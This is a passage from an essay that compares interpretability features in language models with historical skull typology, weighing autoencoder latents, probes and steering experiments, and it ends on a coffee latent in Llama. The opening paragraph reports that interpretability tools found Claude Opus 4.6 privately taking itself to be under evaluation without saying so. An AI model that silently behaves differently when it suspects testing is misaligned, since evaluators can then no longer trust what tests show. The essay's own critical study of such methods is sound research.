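Some newer methods don't use fixed labels. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe a list of activations in ordinary language and a second copy to rebuild the activations from the description. Each list gets its own description, so the method doesn't assume that a label written for one passage also fits another. In pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions pointed to cases in which the model took itself to be under evaluation without mentioning it. But the training rewards only accurate rebuilding, and a partly false description can still help with that. The researchers therefore checked these cases by other means, such as varying the prompt.

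## Where the comparison between skull types and features holds and where it fails

Critics of interpretability have usually compared it with fields other than skull measurement. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recalls an experiment from 2009 in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Standard methods found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because nobody had corrected for the huge number of comparisons. In The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism* (2023), Naomi Saphra compares researchers who study only finished networks with naturalists who explained animals without evolution. There doesn't seem to be a well-known comparison of features with racial types, or with phrenology. The pairings in this table are therefore new, and so are the judgements beside them:

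| Skull typology | Neural networks | Likeness |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing typical skulls | Labelling a latent from its strongest examples | Exact for labels, superficial for latents |
| Sergi's subvarieties | Feature splitting | Partial |
| Ripley's three races and Deniker's ten | Dictionaries that disagree | Partial for size, superficial for seeds |
| Boas's immigrant families | Further training | Partial |
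| Accurate sorting of skulls | Accurate probes | Exact |

### Five pairings

Sergi picked out the most characteristic skulls of a form and then added weaker examples. Researchers label a latent after reading the passages on which it is most active. In both cases the clearest examples define the category and then serve as evidence for it. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study*, an online checklist for claims about autoencoders, calls this circular. If someone labeled a latent "deception" after reading deceptive passages, its activity on those passages cannot confirm the label. But Sergi's choice of specimens shaped the types themselves, whereas an autoencoder learns its latents before anybody chooses examples. A latent can therefore be good even if its label is wrong, and anyone with the model can check the latent on unselected text.

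Feature splitting resembles Sergi's growing list of subvarieties because in both cases the number of categories depends on the investigator. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) cites an example from Templeton and colleagues, in which the smallest of three autoencoders had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one two and the largest eleven. But Sergi could add a Greek name whenever he liked, whereas training keeps a latent active only if it lowers the autoencoder's loss. Researchers can also measure whether an extra latent adds information, as Leask and colleagues did. Still, none of this shows that San Francisco has eleven natural parts, because the loss also rewards arbitrary combinations.

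Ripley and Deniker had almost the same data but different rules for merging groups. Two dictionaries of different sizes disagree in much the same way, because someone chose how finely to divide the activations. Dictionaries that differ only in their random seed also disagree, even though the rule and the data are identical, as if Ripley had repeated his own analysis and found different races each time. In one way this is worse than his disagreement with Deniker, but researchers can at least count how many latents recur, whereas Ripley just declared that Deniker's races came close to his own.

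Boas's study is a looser match for further training. He compared children who had grown up in different places, whereas further training changes an existing network, which is more like following an adult who emigrates. Training a new network on different text would be closer to what he did. Change also matters less for a network than it did for Ripley, who needed head form to be unaffected by living conditions because he used it to trace ancestry. A latent's label can be right for one version of a model and wrong for the next, and this does no harm if people recheck the label.

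A better lesson from biology is to ask whether two forms are stages of one development. Sergi noticed that rhomboid skulls are common in infants but didn't pursue it. Saphra and her colleagues found that text classifiers trained from different seeds fell into separate clusters, and she worried that one cluster might just be classifiers that were learning more slowly. Versions saved during training showed that some classifiers did move to the better cluster, but those near the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it, so the clusters were not just early and late stages of the same training.

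Accuracy does not settle whether a probe or a way of sorting skulls has found a real category. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a test on BERT, an older language model, with all its weights randomized, so the model had learned nothing. A probe on its activations for 300 sentences from film reviews still predicted better than chance whether each was positive or negative. Presumably good and bad reviews used different words, and some of that difference carried through the random weights into the activations. The probe's accuracy was real, but it was not evidence that the network had a concept of sentiment, just as accurate sorting of Black and white Americans' skulls is not evidence of two natural kinds.

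### What researchers can do to a network

Anthropologists could never examine people as thoroughly as researchers can examine neural networks. Flower and Turner could not agree on where to start measuring a skull. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) compares the data available on a network to a perfect map of someone's brain, with an electrode for every neuron. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) adds that the observations are exact, the experiments are perfectly reproducible and researchers can intervene at any point.

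However, complete data about a system do not by themselves explain how it works. Biologists have mapped every neuron and connection in a tiny worm's nervous system, but the map alone was not enough to describe how that system produces the worm's behaviour (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024).

Researchers can also copy a network and train the copies differently. Boas couldn't raise the same child in both Palermo and New York, so he had to match families by their date of emigration. Researchers can plant known features in artificial data and see whether a method finds them, as Korznikov and colleagues did, whereas Sergi had no skulls of known type on which to test how well he sorted by eye.

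In a few cases, researchers have worked out what a network learned in detail. The best-known example is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 plus 5 is 2. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues found that a small network did this by turning numbers into angles. On a twelve-hour clock, 9 is 270 degrees and 5 is 150 degrees. Together they make 420 degrees, which is the same position as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. A network can calculate this from the sines and cosines of the two angles:

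cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

For 9 and 5, this gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, which is the cosine of 60 degrees. The calculation needs sines as well as cosines, so the explanation implies that the network must represent both. Researchers can look for them, remove them and see whether the addition fails. But this was a small network with a single task, and most labelled latents in large models have no such explanation.

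Interventions can also mislead. Suppose a layer has two activations, with values (1, 0) on French text and (−1, 0) on English text. The first number tracks the language, but nothing later in the network uses it. Raising the second would switch the output to French, but it is always zero on ordinary text. A researcher tests the diagonal direction between the two, along which French text scores about 0.7 and English text about −0.7. He raises an English passage to the French score along this direction, which changes its activations from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The output switches to French, and he concludes that the network uses this direction to represent language, although it never does so on ordinary text. He could have caught the mistake by changing the first number alone, which has no effect, and by recording the second on ordinary text.

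*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) cites work by Makelov and colleagues on illusions of this kind. Removing part of a network can cause the opposite mistake. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that other pathways sometimes compensate for the loss, which makes an important part look useless. But a researcher who suspects either problem can run another experiment, which Ripley could not do with the Alpine race.

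Variation also has different sources in the two fields. Sergi's skulls came from thousands of people, each with their own parents and childhood. A latent's values on a thousand passages all come from one network and differ only because the passages do. If a Golden Gate Bridge latent activates weakly on a passage about the Brooklyn Bridge, that activation is not an imperfect individual of the Golden Gate type. The closest equivalent to a human population would be a set of networks trained from different seeds, and population thinking applies more naturally to those.

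Mixture is a better explanation for networks than it was for skulls. Typologists often explained skulls that fit no type as mixtures, with no way to check. A network, however, adds weighted numbers together, so its activations can be a sum of several directions. Someone who uses superposition to explain a neuron that responds to both cats and cars is not necessarily making Ripley's excuse. But a sum can be divided in many ways, as 7 is both 3 + 4 and 5 + 2, so the researcher still has to show which directions the network added.

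### Real units, useful descriptions or clusters

Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a strong case that features are real. They compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists had to infer from what they could observe. A network that answers new questions correctly must have picked up regularities in its training data, and they argue that it therefore contains structure for researchers to find. They also require an explanation's intermediate steps, as well as its outputs, to match the network's activations at each layer. For example, one program might add hours on a clock using angles while another looks up the answers in a table. Both would give the same sums, but only the first program's steps would match those in Nanda's network.

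If they are right, unstable dictionaries may only mean that the instruments are still poor. Some critics see no sign of better ones. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that no finding from the past decade and a half has held up. That seems too sweeping, given the work on modular addition. A more serious problem is that structure need not break down into a unique list of features. In the earlier example of hue, two different dictionaries rebuild exactly the same activations, so we cannot choose between them by checking how well they match the activations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the ideal explanation is unique, but we would need another way to recognize it when comparing these two dictionaries.

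*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) rejects the search for one true list of features and objects to phrases like "the true, disentangled features", which it quotes from *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*. Biologists may treat a neuron's firing as a single event in one explanation and break it down into the opening and closing of ion channels in another, and neither description is more real. Feature splitting looks like a failure only to people who expect a single correct level of detail. Someone studying how a model answers questions about American states may need one latent for San Francisco, while someone studying its knowledge of the city may need eleven.

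Part of the disagreement is about what "feature" means. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds that researchers use the word for single neurons, directions, units of an autoencoder and parts of circuits. Williams and colleagues recommend a distinction from philosophy between a vehicle, the part of the network that carries information, and its content, what the information is about. If a direction carries information about the Golden Gate Bridge, the direction is the vehicle and the bridge is its content. Two autoencoders can find different vehicles even if the model clearly has information about the bridge.

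Usefulness is a weak test of features because almost any scheme is useful for something. Ripley's three races, for example, were a handy summary of his maps. Washburn complained that almost no racial classifications had a stated purpose, and that complaint applies here too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also favours useful explanations over true ones, but it proposes that researchers state which questions an explanation should answer and then measure the explanation's errors. A label can then be wrong for its purpose even if no single list of features is correct.

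The philosopher Richard Boyd's account of natural kinds offers a position between these two. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025), a paper on evaluating AI, summarizes his idea of a homeostatic property cluster. Some mechanism makes the properties in such a cluster tend to occur together, but no member needs to have all of them and the boundaries can be fuzzy. Species are the standard example. A species can be a real kind without an essence because shared ancestry and reproduction keep its members similar, even though individuals vary and hybrids exist.

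A feature could be real in the same way. Its cluster might include activity on certain passages, a particular effect on the output and links to certain other features. The mechanism would be the trained weights that produce the activity and respond to it. A Golden Gate Bridge feature could still be real if it responded weakly to other bridges, because such a kind doesn't need a sharp boundary.

People could use "fuzzy boundaries" to excuse as many exceptions as they once excused with "mixture". Requiring a mechanism prevents this, because the mechanism has to connect the particular properties that people infer from one another. Ripley reported that people usually inherit physical traits independently, so he had no mechanism to explain why the traits of the Alpine race would occur together. Shared ancestry explains some of the resemblance between skulls from one region, but it gives no reason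 to expect long-headed people to be gentle. The sines and cosines in modular addition meet this requirement because the calculation needs both.

Kästner and Crook (2024) also call for mechanisms in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, because they think studying a system piece by piece fails to show how it works as a whole. Boyd's account probably best describes the features for which researchers have found a mechanism. For most latents, researchers have only a label and perhaps a steering experiment, and it is safer to call these latents useful descriptions until someone traces how the network produces and uses them.

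### Six tests for a type

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warned that researchers relied too much on intuitions from individual examples, and asked for hypotheses that experiments could refute. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) says that many current interpretations still fall short. The failure of skull typology suggests six tests for anyone who claims that a labelled latent is a real type:

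1. Report its activity on a fair sample of text, including weak activity and relevant passages on which it is inactive. Flower's percentages revealed what the average European skull had hidden.
2. Repeat the analysis with new seeds and dictionary sizes.
3. Run the same analysis on a network that cannot contain the feature, such as one with random weights. Partly trained networks are also useful, because they can show when the feature appeared.
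4. Try the latent in new contexts, and look again after further training.
5. Change the activations, at normal strength as well as at extreme values, and check for effects that the label would not predict.
6. Say beforehand which results would make you give up the label.

A latent doesn't have to pass every test to be worth studying. Researchers looking for ideas about how a model works can start with a doubtful label, but they need much stronger evidence that the label is right before using a "deception" latent to monitor a model.

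A unit that passes one test may fail another. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, sets two conditions for saying that part of a model represents a concept. It must be active on instances of the concept, and removing or changing it must alter the part the concept plays in the model's predictions. He concludes that the single units people have proposed often meet neither condition well. A unit that met both might still be missing from the next dictionary of features.

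### A latent for coffee

Ronge and colleagues, who adopt Freiesleben's conditions, provide a good example for these tests. They used Llama 3.1 8B to repeat some of Templeton and colleagues' experiments, with public autoencoders that have about 32,000 latents per layer. One latent in layer 18 was automatically labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms".

To see how the latent's activity varied, the researchers wrote sentences at four levels of relatedness to coffee, from quantum physics to a cappuccino in a coffeehouse. Both the average and the highest activation rose with each level of relatedness. This is better than reading only the strongest examples, but the researchers chose the sentences and could not test the latent on a large body of text. The latent also missed some coffee terms in a longer passage, including "ristretto" and "crema".

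The latent did well in new contexts. It was active on coffee words in German and Japanese translations, and the surrounding English words made little difference. Another latent in the same layer, labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee", did much worse. It was active after "cup of" and "drank", even when the drink was poison, but inactive on the word "coffee" by itself.

Changing the coffee latent had the expected effects. The model normally continued "My favorite drink is" with margaritas and mojitos, but with the latent turned up it chose coffee. The researchers also gave it a sentence about a part of a Swedish breakfast that comes mainly from Brazil. The model normally continued with "100% Arabica coffee", but with the latent pushed down it wrote "100% natural" and then wrote about vitamins and protein. By their description of the method, a setting of −1 would have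 cancelled the latent's contribution, but they used −2, which goes beyond removing it. The experiment therefore shows that the direction can suppress mentions of coffee, but removing the latent would better test what it normally does.

All these results come from one set of autoencoders trained on the real Llama, with no other seeds and no random control. Heap and colleagues found that random networks readily produce latents for single words, so a latent for the English word "coffee" would prove little. The translations are stronger evidence, because nothing in a random network would make it treat the English and Japanese words for coffee alike. Training autoencoders from other seeds would show whether the latent recurs, and running the chat version of Llama would show whether it persists after further training.

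There is some reason to doubt that it is the model's only unit for coffee. Layer 18 has five latents with coffee in their labels. Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms to suit each label, such as "WiFi" for the latent about cafés and coffee culture. They then compared how active all five latents were on each set of terms, after adjusting for the latents' different ranges. Only two of the five were the most active on the terms chosen for them, and one would be expected to be by chance. One of those two, the latent for "mentions of coffee and related terms", was also nearly four times as active as the latent for "references to coffee and its cultural significance" on the terms chosen for the second latent. The labels therefore distinguish the five latents poorly, although the terms were few and the latents may differ in ways that nobody has described.

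Ronge and colleagues also found a latent in layer 29 whose label, "references to coffee", clearly failed, because the latent was active on "coffin" as well. They gave the model a sentence about people lowering something at a funeral, and it continued with "coffin". When they pushed the latent far down, the model wrote "casket" instead. The latent seems to track the letters "coff", so the label was wrong even though the intervention worked. For the latent in layer 18, a fair test, set in advance, would be whether it responds to coffee in untested languages and much less strongly to tea. If it passed, "coffee words in several languages" would be a justified label for one latent in one autoencoder, but calling it Llama's concept of coffee would require the missing tests too.
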